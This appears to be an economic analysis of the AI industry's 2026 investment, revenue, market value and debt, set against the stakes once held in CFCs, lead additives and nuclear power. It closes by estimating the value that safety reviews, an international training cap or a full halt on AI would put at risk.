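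Nearly all of the $16 billion depends on comparing nuclear power with coal. AI Impacts thinks that nuclear power could at best match the price of natural gas, so replacing gas would save almost nothing directly. It would still avoid about $20 billion in climate damage and 2,000 deaths a year. Since gas and wind have replaced much of America's coal, the comparison with coal looks increasingly out of date.

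The assumed price of nuclear power is also optimistic. AI Impacts starts with a current cost of $150 per megawatt-hour, of which construction makes up $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, which would reduce construction to $30 and the total to $60. But this assumes that better regulation could remove the whole difference. Cook's evidence suggests that poor management caused some of it, and South Korea may have other advantages, such as experienced builders and lower wages.

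The German estimate is more reliable because it concerns plants that already existed. AI Impacts takes it from a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, who found that closing half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs. They also estimated $1.8 billion a year in climate damage and 1,100 extra deaths from air pollution. They valued the reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk at only $0.2 billion, a figure that depends heavily on how likely a severe accident is and how much people would pay to avoid one.

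For Italy, AI Impacts uses a claim by a pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 that giving up nuclear power had cost the country more than €50 billion. AI Impacts converts this to €1.8 billion a year, although dividing €50 billion by the 21 years since the referendum gives €2.4 billion. The government wanted support for new reactors, so it had a reason to choose a high number.

Most of these benefits would have gone to electricity customers and people breathing cleaner air. Utilities would have kept only part of the savings, and nobody would have paid them for most of the lives saved. The estimates measure what a country might gain from a technology, so they cannot be added to the utilities' investment or compared directly with a company's expected profits.

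## Measuring the AI industry at the end of 2026

The four companies that spend most on data centres expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and roughly two-thirds of that is probably for AI. Investors value Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend almost entirely on AI, at about $6 trillion in total. Sales are much smaller. Anthropic, which published its accounts for the first time in October, had sales running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. The large cloud companies have debts and commitments of more than $4 trillion. These sums overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the stake.

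### What companies are spending

Capital expenditure is the best-documented measure because the largest spenders report it every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares their latest forecasts with those from January.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October | Spent from July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
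| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Microsoft | About $140 billion | $170 billion | About $45 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| **Total** | **$630–660 billion** | **$720–740 billion** | **$210 billion** |

Results so far suggest that the October forecast is realistic and may even be low. The four companies had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, including about $297 billion by Amazon and Microsoft. Those two have $93 billion of their combined forecast left for the last quarter, but they spent about $124 billion in the third. If they keep up that pace and the other two meet their forecasts, the total will be $750 billion to $770 billion. Part of the gap between Amazon and Microsoft's forecast and their spending may come from accounting, because Amazon's forecast covers only cash payments, whereas Fitzgerald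 also counts some leased equipment.

The same four companies spent roughly $150 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, according to their annual reports. They spent about $250 billion in 2024. Their spending grew almost fivefold from 2022 to 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks it will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027.

The research firm TrendForce also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies. It expects the nine companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, a little over twice as much as in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

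Rising prices explain part of this growth. TrendForce expects shipments of AI servers, the computers that hold AI chips, to increase by almost 36 per cent in 2027, and revenue from them to increase by more than 90 per cent, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion. Revenue per server would therefore rise by about 40 per cent. Newer servers are more powerful, which accounts for some of the increase, but TrendForce also points to shortages, especially of memory chips.

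### How much of the spending is for AI

None of these totals is for AI alone. Amazon builds warehouses, and all the cloud companies buy ordinary servers to store files and run websites.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion (65 per cent) of the company's $78.7 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter. If that share holds all year, about $77 billion of Amazon's capital expenditure will fall outside AWS. Subtracting it leaves roughly $650 billion for the four companies.

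The four companies' total spending includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI. The research firm IDC put sales of all servers at $166.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $665 billion at an annual rate. TrendForce's figure of $479 billion for AI servers is 72 per cent of that, and TrendForce expects the AI share to reach 81 per cent in 2027. If spending on buildings and other equipment divides in the same way, the four companies are spending about $470 billion to $530 billion on AI in 2026, or 64 to 72 per cent of their total.

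An estimate based on AI server purchases gives a similar answer. Alphabet says that about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. If the nine companies in TrendForce's forecast buy three-quarters of all AI servers, worth $359 billion, and spend on data centres in the same proportion as Alphabet, their AI spending would be about $550 billion, or 58 per cent of the $957 billion. If they bought every AI server, the share would be 77 per cent.

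Two-thirds is therefore a reasonable estimate, though AI is hard to separate from the companies' other business. Meta uses AI chips to choose advertisements and posts as well as to train frontier models. Amazon reports that customers who spend more on AI buy more of its ordinary cloud services.

The nine companies' capital spending will total about $1.4 trillion for 2025 and 2026, according to TrendForce's figures. If two-thirds of that is for AI, the AI share is more than $900 billion. Not all of it is sunk, because ordinary cloud services could use many of the buildings and power connections. The servers age quickly, so companies have to keep buying them just to maintain what they have. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, and its accounts write off about a sixth of their original value each year.

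### What investors think the companies are worth

The listed companies' values in this table come from Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026).

| Company | Value | Date | Dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $3.8 trillion | November 2026 | Also sells office software, ordinary cloud services and games |
| Nvidia | $3.6 trillion | November 2026 | Earns most of its money from AI chips |
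| SpaceX | $1.95 trillion | November 2026 | Owns the developer xAI, but also sells rocket launches and satellite internet |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | 19 November 2026 | Almost total |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | March 2026 | Almost total |

OpenAI's value comes from the price investors paid in a private funding round, so it is older and less reliable than the others. xAI has no market value of its own because it belongs to SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

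The four listed companies in the table were worth $11.1 trillion. Only Apple and Microsoft ranked above Nvidia, so Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle were each worth less than Nvidia, and all eight companies together were worth less than $25.5 trillion. If all American shares are worth about $75 trillion, which is a rough assumption, the first four companies make up 15 per cent of the market and all eight make up at most 34 per cent. The share for all eight is probably closer to 34 per cent, since several of the other four are also worth trillions.

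Market values on any one day can be misleading. In the week Anthropic listed its shares, Nasdaq-listed companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value, then prices partly recovered, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

Market value can also far exceed what investors have put in. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it listed and still had $131 billion of it. It then raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, so investors had supplied about $222 billion to a company worth $1.75 trillion. Most of the remaining $1.5 trillion reflects future profit that shareholders expect, but they would still feel the loss if that value disappeared.

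### Separating the AI part of a company's value

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI are the simplest companies to count, because nearly all of their combined $6.2 trillion value rests on AI. Other companies' AI businesses must also be worth something, so about $6 trillion is a conservative estimate for the industry.

For a company with many products, an analyst can estimate the value of its AI business by subtracting the value of everything else from the company's total value, but the result depends heavily on how the other products are valued. Suppose a cloud company is worth $3 trillion and earns $100 billion a year from businesses that do not need AI. If investors usually pay 20 times yearly profit for such businesses, they are worth $2 trillion, and AI accounts for the other $1 trillion. If investors would pay 25 times profit, the AI part falls to $500 billion, and at 30 times it falls to zero.

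Another method is to watch how share prices react to news about AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) links recent market volatility partly to repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. But interest rates and energy prices were also rising at the time, and Nvidia's chief executive resigned, so a fall in Microsoft's shares that month could reflect any of these.

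Both methods can miss the burden that AI places on a company's other businesses. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which is the cash left from their operations after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. If investors doubt that AI will repay this spending, the spending could make a company's shares worth less.

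### What the developers earn

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to file before selling shares to the public, updated its published results through September. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four gives an annual rate of $68 billion.

Growth has slowed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue more than doubled from $4.8 billion in the first quarter to about $11.5 billion in the second, but rose by only about 48 per cent in the third. Even that pace cannot last long, because eight more quarters of it would take Anthropic's sales above $1.5 trillion a year.

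Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it bought $5 billion of short-term computing power, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic's reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.3 billion, is misleading. Mowshowitz explains that the company had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did those shares, and it had to record the increase as a loss. Recording this loss took no cash out of the company, which had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

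OpenAI does not publish full accounts. It said its annualized revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, and in March 2026 it reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. Its revenue has probably grown considerably since then, so it would be unfair to compare the March figure with Anthropic's from the third quarter.

The two companies may also count sales differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* notes that Anthropic's gross accounting makes its revenue look larger than that of companies using the net method. If a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company that keeps $20, the developer records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs under the gross method. Under the net method, it records $80 of revenue and the same profit.

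### How good the forecasts have been

In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030. To reach that from $24 billion a year, its revenue would have to grow by nearly 80 per cent annually. The Information had reported in November 2025 that Anthropic expected revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue almost reached that annual rate. Amazon's chief executive told investors in October that AWS could have yearly revenue of $1 trillion within five to ten years, though that would include ordinary cloud services.

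Recent forecasts have mostly been too low.

| What the company forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | $10 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Anthropic's annual rate of revenue by the end of 2026 | $20–26 billion | $47 billion by late May, $68 billion in the third quarter |
| Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | About $11.5 billion |
| Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 | $559 million | $974 million |

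The first two forecasts come from reports by CNBC and Reuters, and the others from figures Anthropic reportedly gave its investors.

This record is a reason to take the companies' expectations seriously, but it is too short to show whether their 2030 forecasts will hold. Every result in the table comes from a boom. American utilities could have pointed to a similar record before demand for electricity slowed in the 1970s. People also pay more attention to developers that succeeded than to those that missed their targets and faded away.

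Based on its expected growth, Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company could probably get out of some of these commitments. For example, it rents data centres from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. The total is therefore what Anthropic plans to spend, and the company must pay only part of it whatever happens.

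### Counting the same money twice

Cloud companies' spending on chips is also Nvidia's revenue. Suppose users pay a developer $10 billion for AI services in one year. The developer pays a cloud company $8 billion for computing power, the cloud company buys $6 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia pays a manufacturer $1.5 billion to make them.

| Company | Sales, $ billion | Value added, $ billion |
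|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 2 |
| Cloud company | 8 | 8 |
| Nvidia | 6 | 4.5 |
| Chip manufacturer | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **25.5** | **16** |

Total sales are $25.5 billion, but the four companies have produced only $16 billion of goods and services: $10 billion of AI services for users and $6 billion of new chips. The cloud company's value added equals its sales because national accounts treat the chips as an investment that will last several years and do not deduct their cost all at once.

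Adding the cloud company's $6 billion of capital expenditure to the $25.5 billion of sales would give $31.5 billion, but it would count the chips again, because the capital expenditure and Nvidia's revenue are the same payment. The real figures overlap in the same way. TrendForce's $479 billion of AI server sales is largely part of the nine companies' $957 billion of capital expenditure, so adding the two would give $1.4 trillion, which is as much as 50 per cent too high.

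Commitments can overlap in the same way. Alphabet has agreed to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies in future years, and Anthropic has agreed to rent computing power from Alphabet. Alphabet may be buying some of its equipment to serve Anthropic, in which case both companies' commitments include the cost of the same machines.

Market values are safer to add, because each company's value depends on its profit after paying suppliers. Adding them still double-counts some value when one company owns shares in another. Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet all own part of Anthropic, so some of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion is counted again in their market values.

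### When suppliers finance their customers

Some suppliers invest in their own customers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. In the same deal, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft that would run on Nvidia chips. Some of the money Nvidia and Microsoft invested could therefore return to them as sales.

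Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, the developer might spend it all on cloud computing, and the cloud company might then buy $6 billion of chips from the chip maker. The chip maker would report $6 billion of sales even if no user had paid for anything. If the developer then failed, the chip maker would lose both its investment and a source of future orders.

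The Bank of England calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", but circular deals do not explain most of Anthropic's revenue so far. When it filed its accounts, the company had spent only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so its customers' payments must have covered most of its costs. The risk will be greater if it has to use investors' money to meet its much larger commitments.

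### Lenders and bondholders

The large cloud companies used to pay for most of their data centres from their profits. As their free cash flow has shrunk, they have turned to lenders. The Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Together with chip makers and data-centre operators, they are borrowing more than the British government.

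The Bank of England estimates that the large cloud companies' debts and commitments now exceed $4 trillion. This includes ordinary borrowing, leases, promises to buy equipment and guarantees of other companies' debts, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It also covers SpaceX, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026). The $4 trillion is the most the companies might have to pay, and much of it would pay for things they receive. Lenders' possible losses are smaller. But if expected AI revenue fell, the companies would still owe money for data centres they no longer wanted.

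Some of the borrowing does not appear in the cloud companies' own debts. Meta owns 20 per cent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It will invest about $8 billion, and other investors will supply the remaining $33 billion. Meta will rent the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029. Its capital expenditure therefore understates the total investment that depends on its plans.

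The need for outside money will probably grow. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that about half would come from outside the large cloud companies, mostly as debt. If TrendForce is right, the nine companies will spend nearly $2.5 trillion in 2026 and 2027 alone, though not all of it on AI.

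Other borrowers might gain from a slowdown. The Bank thinks demand for money to build data centres may be pushing up interest rates around the world for households, governments and other businesses.

### Savers, suppliers and local communities

Millions of people own AI shares they didn't choose, because their pension funds track the whole stock market. If American shares are worth $75 trillion, a saver with $100,000 in such a fund has about $10,000 in Nvidia and Microsoft combined. If both companies lost half their value, the saver would have a modest loss of about $5,000.

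Suppliers could lose large orders if AI were curbed. In the three months to July 2026, the computer maker Dell sold $16.4 billion of AI servers and took orders for another $60.9 billion. It ended the quarter with $95 billion of unfilled orders, almost six times that quarter's AI server sales. Memory makers have also grown with AI. In July, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in one of the largest share sales ever.

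Power companies may be exposed for longer than chip makers. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a power station and cables for a new data centre, and plans to recover the cost over 30 years. If the data centre closes after five years, the utility's shareholders or its other customers will have to pay most of the bill, as they did for cancelled reactors. The risk is smaller if the data centre's owner has signed a long contract with minimum payments.

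Most data centre jobs end when the building opens, because a finished data centre needs few staff. A halt to new projects would therefore affect builders and electricians almost immediately, even if every existing data centre stayed open.

Local governments collect tax from data centres for as long as the centres operate. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. Much of that comes from a tax on the computers inside, so revenue would fall as the computers aged if companies stopped replacing them. Places that offered tax exemptions to attract data centres have less revenue at stake.

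### China

TrendForce's $957 billion forecast covers the four largest American spenders, Oracle, and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). If TrendForce counts spending as the American companies do, subtracting the four largest American spenders' share leaves about $220 billion to $240 billion for Oracle and the Chinese companies. Even if Oracle accounted for only a small part of that, the four Chinese companies together would be spending about as much as Amazon, so most of the private money at stake is American.

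In May 2024 the Chinese state set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), mostly from the finance ministry and state-owned banks. The fund invests in all kinds of chips, so only part of that sum counts as investment in AI. Besides profit, the government wants China to make the advanced chips that the United States refuses to sell it, so it may keep funding them even if they lose money.

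## Putting the four industries on one scale

Relative to the economy, American companies are investing about four times as much in AI each year as utilities invested in reactors in the early 1980s. The two leading AI developers' sales are 4 to 13 times as large a share of world output as CFC sales were in 1987. The gap looks far wider when measured by market value, but it reverses when measured by accumulated capital. As a share of output, American utilities had invested more in reactors by 1990 than AI companies put into data centres in 2025 and 2026.

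### The price and output figures

The calculations below convert old sums into 2026 dollars using the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything the American economy produces. Its yearly values come from *Gross domestic product (implicit price deflator)* on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The index was 53.134 in 1987 and 131.783 in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, so prices were about two and a half times as high in early 2026 as in 1987.

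American output for past years comes from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Total, Transactions*, and world output from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. Full-year figures for 2026 are not yet available, so the ones used here are estimates. American output was $30.8 trillion in 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent, before adjusting for inflation, in the third quarter of 2026. Assuming growth of 5.5 per cent for the whole year gives $32.5 trillion. Applying the same rate to world output, which was $118 trillion in 2025, gives about $125 trillion.

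### Two conversions in full

The $2.7 billion CFC market that the Los Angeles Times reported in March 1988 was almost certainly the world market. A British minister told Parliament in December 1987 that factories worldwide had made about 1.03 million tonnes of the four main CFCs in 1986, including 300,000 tonnes in the United States, according to Hansard (1987). At the National Academies' price, the American part was worth only about $675 million. Treating the $2.7 billion as sales in 1987:

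In 2026 dollars: $2.7 billion × 131.783 ÷ 53.134 = **$6.7 billion**

Share of world output: $2.7 billion ÷ $17,469 billion = **0.015 per cent**

Anthropic's sales were running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's at $24 billion a year in March. Together that is $92 billion, or 0.074 per cent of world output. This total is about 14 times CFC sales when both are in 2026 dollars, but only about five times when both are taken as shares of world output. The second ratio is smaller because the world economy, measured in dollars, has grown about sevenfold since 1987, much faster than prices.

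For nuclear power, utilities were spending roughly $12 billion a year on new reactors. Taking 1982 as a typical year of construction:

In 2026 dollars: $12 billion × 131.783 ÷ 45.759 = **$34.6 billion**

Share of American output: $12 billion ÷ $3,344 billion = **0.36 per cent**

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are spending about $500 billion on AI in 2026, the middle of the earlier estimate. That is 1.5 per cent of American output, just over four times the nuclear industry's share. In 2026 dollars, it is more than 14 times nuclear spending.

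The nuclear estimate spreads the cost evenly over ten years, so it doesn't show how much was spent in the peak year, which nobody recorded separately. But utilities' financing of all types of power plant came to about $28 billion in 1982, or 0.84 per cent of output, so nuclear construction alone must have been well below that. As a share of output, the four companies' AI spending is nearly twice as large as all that power-plant financing.

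### The comparison table

The ranges reflect the uncertainty in the original figures.

| Measure and industry | Place and date | Original dollars | 2026 dollars | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly sales** | | | | |
| CFCs | World, 1987 | $1–3 billion | $2.5–7.4 billion | 0.006–0.017% of world |
| CFCs | US, 1987 | $0.7–0.8 billion | $1.7–2.0 billion | 0.014–0.016% of US |
| Lead additives | US, 1974–1977 | $0.4–0.55 billion | $2.1–2.3 billion | 0.026% of US |
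| Nuclear power | US, 1980s | No good figure | – | – |
| AI services, two developers | World, 2026 | At least $92 billion | Same | 0.07% of world |
| AI servers | World, 2026 | $479 billion | Same | 0.38% of world |
| **Yearly investment** | | | | |
| CFCs and lead additives | – | No good figure | – | – |
| Nuclear power | US, about 1982 | $10–14 billion | $29–40 billion | 0.30–0.42% of US |
| AI, four companies | 2026 | $470–530 billion | Same | 1.4–1.6% of US |
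| **Accumulated capital** | | | | |
| CFCs | – | No good figure | – | – |
| Lead additives | US, 1974 | About $0.2 billion | About $1 billion | 0.01% of US |
| Nuclear power | US, to 1990 | $140–210 billion | $480–740 billion | 5.4–8.3% of US |
| AI | 2025 and 2026 | $700–930 billion | Same | 2.2–2.9% of US |
| **Customers' equipment** | | | | |
| CFCs | US, about 1990 | $100–135 billion | $200–310 billion | 1.4–2.4% of US |
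| Lead additives and AI | – | No good figure | – | – |
| Nuclear power | – | None: appliances run on any electricity | – | – |
| **Market value** | | | | |
| CFCs and nuclear power | – | No good figure | – | – |
| Lead additives, Ethyl only | US, 1962 | $0.2 billion | $1.7 billion | 0.03% of US |
| AI, three companies | November 2026 | $6.2 trillion | Same | 19% of US |

Two rows needed extra assumptions. Utilities spent the nuclear capital over more than twenty years, so converting it all at 1990 prices would undervalue the early plants. The table treats the older plants as 1975 spending and the newer ones as 1982 spending, then adds the converted amounts. For AI capital, the upper figure is two-thirds of what TrendForce's nine companies spent. The lower figure counts only the four largest American companies, assuming they made up the same share of the total in 2025 as in 2026.

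### How many times larger AI is

Dividing the AI figures by those for the older industries gives the following ratios.

| Comparison | By share of output | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' sales with CFC sales | 4–13 | 12–37 |
| AI server sales with CFC sales | 22–67 | 64–190 |
| AI developers' sales with lead additive sales | 3–11 | 10–44 |
| AI server sales with lead additive sales | 15–57 | 53–230 |
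| AI yearly investment with nuclear | 3.5–5.5 | 12–18 |
| AI accumulated capital with nuclear | 0.3–0.5 | 1–2 |
| AI accumulated capital with lead additives | 170–230 | 680–900 |
| AI market value with Ethyl's | About 580 | About 3,700 |

The lead figures cover only American sales, and AI companies' American sales are unknown, so each lead sales range rests on two assumptions. The low end assumes that Americans buy 26 per cent of all AI sold, the same as their share of world output, and the high end assumes that they buy all of it.

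The choice of measure affects the comparison most. AI developers' sales as a share of economic output are 3 to 11 times those of lead additives, but the AI companies' market value is about 580 times Ethyl's. Investors value Anthropic at about 26 times its yearly sales because they expect it to keep growing, while Ethyl's buyer reportedly paid less than its own and Ethyl's combined yearly sales. The market-value ratio is also too high because it compares three AI companies with one maker of lead additives.

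A comparison of sales alone depends most on what counts as AI's product. Server sales are about five times the two developers' sales. The developers' sales are more comparable to CFC sales, because servers are equipment the industry buys to make its product. But a limit on chips would directly affect server sales, so a comparison for that kind of restraint should include them. The ratio of AI sales to CFC sales also changes threefold depending on which CFC compounds are counted, and roughly threefold depending on whether sales are measured in 2026 dollars or as a share of output.

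For nuclear investment, that last choice affects the ratio most, changing it by a factor of 3.4, while the range of construction and AI spending estimates changes it by a factor of less than 1.6.

### Whether nuclear power comes closest

Nuclear power is much closer to AI in the amount of money invested than CFCs or lead additives are. There are no investment figures for the chemical makers, but companies can't keep spending more on plants than they earn in sales for long. Even if CFC producers had spent all their sales revenue on new plants, AI investment would still be more than 20 times as large a share of world output. If lead additive makers had done the same, AI investment would be more than 50 times as large a share of American output. The real gaps were probably far wider, because most of the companies' revenue went on raw materials and other running costs.

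Comparing accumulated capital leads to the same conclusion. Even if the lead-additive plants had cost five times the estimate, AI capital would still be more than 30 times as large as the capital in those plants, relative to the economy.

The AI industry has spent a smaller share of output than utilities did, partly because it started so recently. Including spending before 2025 would narrow the gap only a little. If the four largest American companies spent $200 billion in 2023, a figure between their totals for 2022 and 2024, and a third of their spending over those three years was for AI, that would add about 0.7 per cent of output. Including 2027 would narrow the gap more, since TrendForce's forecast for that year implies AI investment worth another 2 to 3 per cent of American output. That could bring the total to the low end of the nuclear range. But servers wear out much sooner than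 reactors, so some of that spending will only replace old machines.

Sales are harder to compare because electricity customers paid one bill for power from all sources and its delivery. Reactors supplied 15.5 per cent of American electricity in 1985. Total electricity sales are now roughly $500 billion a year, or about 1.5 per cent of American output. If they were at least that large a share in 1985, nuclear electricity was worth about 0.2 per cent of output, roughly the same share as the two AI developers' sales now. This estimate is too rough to go in the table.

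### Adding what customers owned

In the United States, sales of lead additives were a larger share of output than sales of CFCs. Counting customers' equipment reverses the order, because the equipment that used CFCs was worth 1.4 to 2.4 per cent of a year's output, while the lead companies' plants were worth about 0.01 per cent. As a share of output, the CFC equipment comes close to AI's accumulated capital, and the two ranges overlap.

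Counting customers' sales has a similar effect. The CFC industry put sales of goods and services that used CFCs at $28 billion a year, which was 0.5 per cent of American output in 1989. The two AI developers' worldwide sales equal less than 0.3 per cent of American output today, so by this measure the business that depended on CFCs was larger relative to the American economy.

Neither result shows that CFCs had the larger stake overall, because the table has no comparable figures for AI's customers. Many businesses have rebuilt software and working methods around AI, and nobody has estimated what undoing those changes would cost. Their computers would still work without AI, though, whereas a refrigerator could not work without refrigerant. The table has a similar gap for lead. Most American cars ran on leaded petrol in 1974, and they were probably worth much more than the country's refrigerators,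 but many could have used unleaded fuel.

The CFC equipment figure, from the industry and CEI, may also be too high. According to the Los Angeles Times, home air conditioners used CFC-22, which the Montreal Protocol did not originally restrict. If the industry's total includes them, it counts equipment that did not depend on the restricted chemicals.

### How wrong the table could be

The AI sales figure is probably the least complete. It leaves out Google, Microsoft, xAI and every Chinese developer, and its number for OpenAI is from March. If complete sales were twice as large, the ratios based on developers' sales would double.

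The estimate of AI's share of capital spending could be off by about 15 per cent either way. Location is a larger problem, because the four companies also build data centres abroad. If a quarter of their AI spending went abroad, investment within the United States would be 2.6 to 4.1 times the nuclear share, instead of 3.5 to 5.5 times.

The nuclear capital figure depends on when utilities spent the money. Dating the older plants to 1978 instead of 1975 would lower the total from 5.4–8.3 per cent of output to 4.7–7.2 per cent. Dividing everything by 1990 output would lower it to 2.3–3.5 per cent, about the same as AI's share. This last figure is too low because it treats dollars from the early 1970s as if they were worth no more than 1990 dollars, but it shows that the finding that AI's share is smaller is not secure.

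Exchange rates affect the shares of world output. World output in dollars rose by 34 per cent between 1985 and 1987, partly because the dollar fell against other currencies. The same $2.7 billion of CFC sales would have been 0.021 per cent of world output in 1985, compared with 0.015 per cent in 1987.

The choice of price index matters less. The consumer price index rose faster than the GDP deflator, from 113.6 in 1987 to 333.9 in July 2026, according to the US Inflation Calculator. Using it instead of the deflator would raise CFC sales from $6.7 billion to $7.9 billion in 2026 dollars and reduce AI's lead by about a sixth. The shares of output would not change.

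Together, these errors could easily change the nuclear investment ratio by half and the sales ratios by a factor of two or three, but they are too small to close the gap in capital between AI and the makers of lead additives.

### Comparisons to avoid

Comparing AI's market value with one year's CFC sales exaggerates AI's relative size. Dividing $6.2 trillion by $2.7 billion gives about 2,300, but the first figure is a total and the second is yearly, and the ratio isn't adjusted for almost forty years of inflation and growth.

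Commitments are similarly hard to compare. The large cloud companies have more than $4 trillion in debts and commitments, over five times what American utilities spent on reactors, even in 2026 dollars. But the reactor figure covers only money that utilities had already spent.

Other mismatches make AI look too small. The equipment that used CFCs was worth up to $310 billion in 2026 dollars, more than three times the two AI developers' yearly sales. Comparing the equipment's total value with a single year of sales would make CFCs look like the bigger industry.

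AI's forecasts are better compared with what the nuclear industry once planned. At the prices utilities expected to pay, the reactors they had running or on order at the end of 1974 would have cost 2.9 to 4.3 per cent of that year's American output. The Bank of England cited an estimate of more than $5 trillion for AI infrastructure over five years, which is about 4 per cent of one year's world output, or 15 per cent of American output. Relative to output, AI's planned expansion is therefore about one to five times as large as the nuclear plans of 1974, depending on how much of it companies build in the United States.

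## How much of the AI stake different restrictions would put at risk

A safety review that delayed new AI models by three to six months would put perhaps $40 billion to $230 billion at risk. A permanent international cap on training could destroy $3.5 trillion to $5.1 trillion, and a halt that also switched off existing models could destroy $5.7 trillion to $6.4 trillion. These are rough estimates based mainly on share prices in November 2026. A cap would cost investors 60 to 80 per cent as much as a halt, even though today's models would keep running, because investors are mostly paying for profits from models not yet built.

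### Three possible restrictions

Under a safety review, a developer would submit a finished model to a regulator for testing and wait for approval before selling it, but could keep training other models in the meantime. OpenAI supports official testing before release and, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that would do the testing.

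*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China forbid any training run that used more than a set amount of computing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how this limit would work. Governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research into training powerful models with less computing. Each country would let others verify that it was complying. People could keep using existing models.

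A full halt would also shut down models already in use. Barnett treats this as a last resort for countries that do not trust the monitoring. They could unplug their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but they would lose the economic benefits of their existing models.

### Existing models and future ones

About $212 billion of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion market value in November was cash, which a restriction would not destroy. The other $1.54 trillion reflected expected future profits, only some of which could come from existing models.

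The financial research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic kept about 44 per cent of its second-quarter revenue after the direct costs of its service, but before staff, sales and taxes. The table shows two guesses at what Anthropic's existing models would be worth under a cap, at a 10 per cent discount rate.

| | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from existing models | $136 billion | $68 billion |
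| Share kept as profit | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly profit | $40.8 billion | $13.6 billion |
| How long the profit lasts | For ever | Ten years |
| Present value of existing models | $408 billion | $84 billion |
| **Value that rests on future models** | **$1,130 billion** | **$1,454 billion** |

In the first case, businesses keep finding uses for today's models, and Anthropic's revenue doubles from its third-quarter rate. Anthropic keeps its customers because nobody can train a much better model. In the second case, its revenue stays level until rivals match the best permitted model and competition removes the profit.

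On these assumptions, 65 to 83 per cent of Anthropic's market value depends on future models. PitchBook's analysis also suggests a large share. The firm calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the third-quarter rate, to justify the $965 billion at which investors valued it earlier in 2026. Anthropic's value has since risen by 80 per cent.

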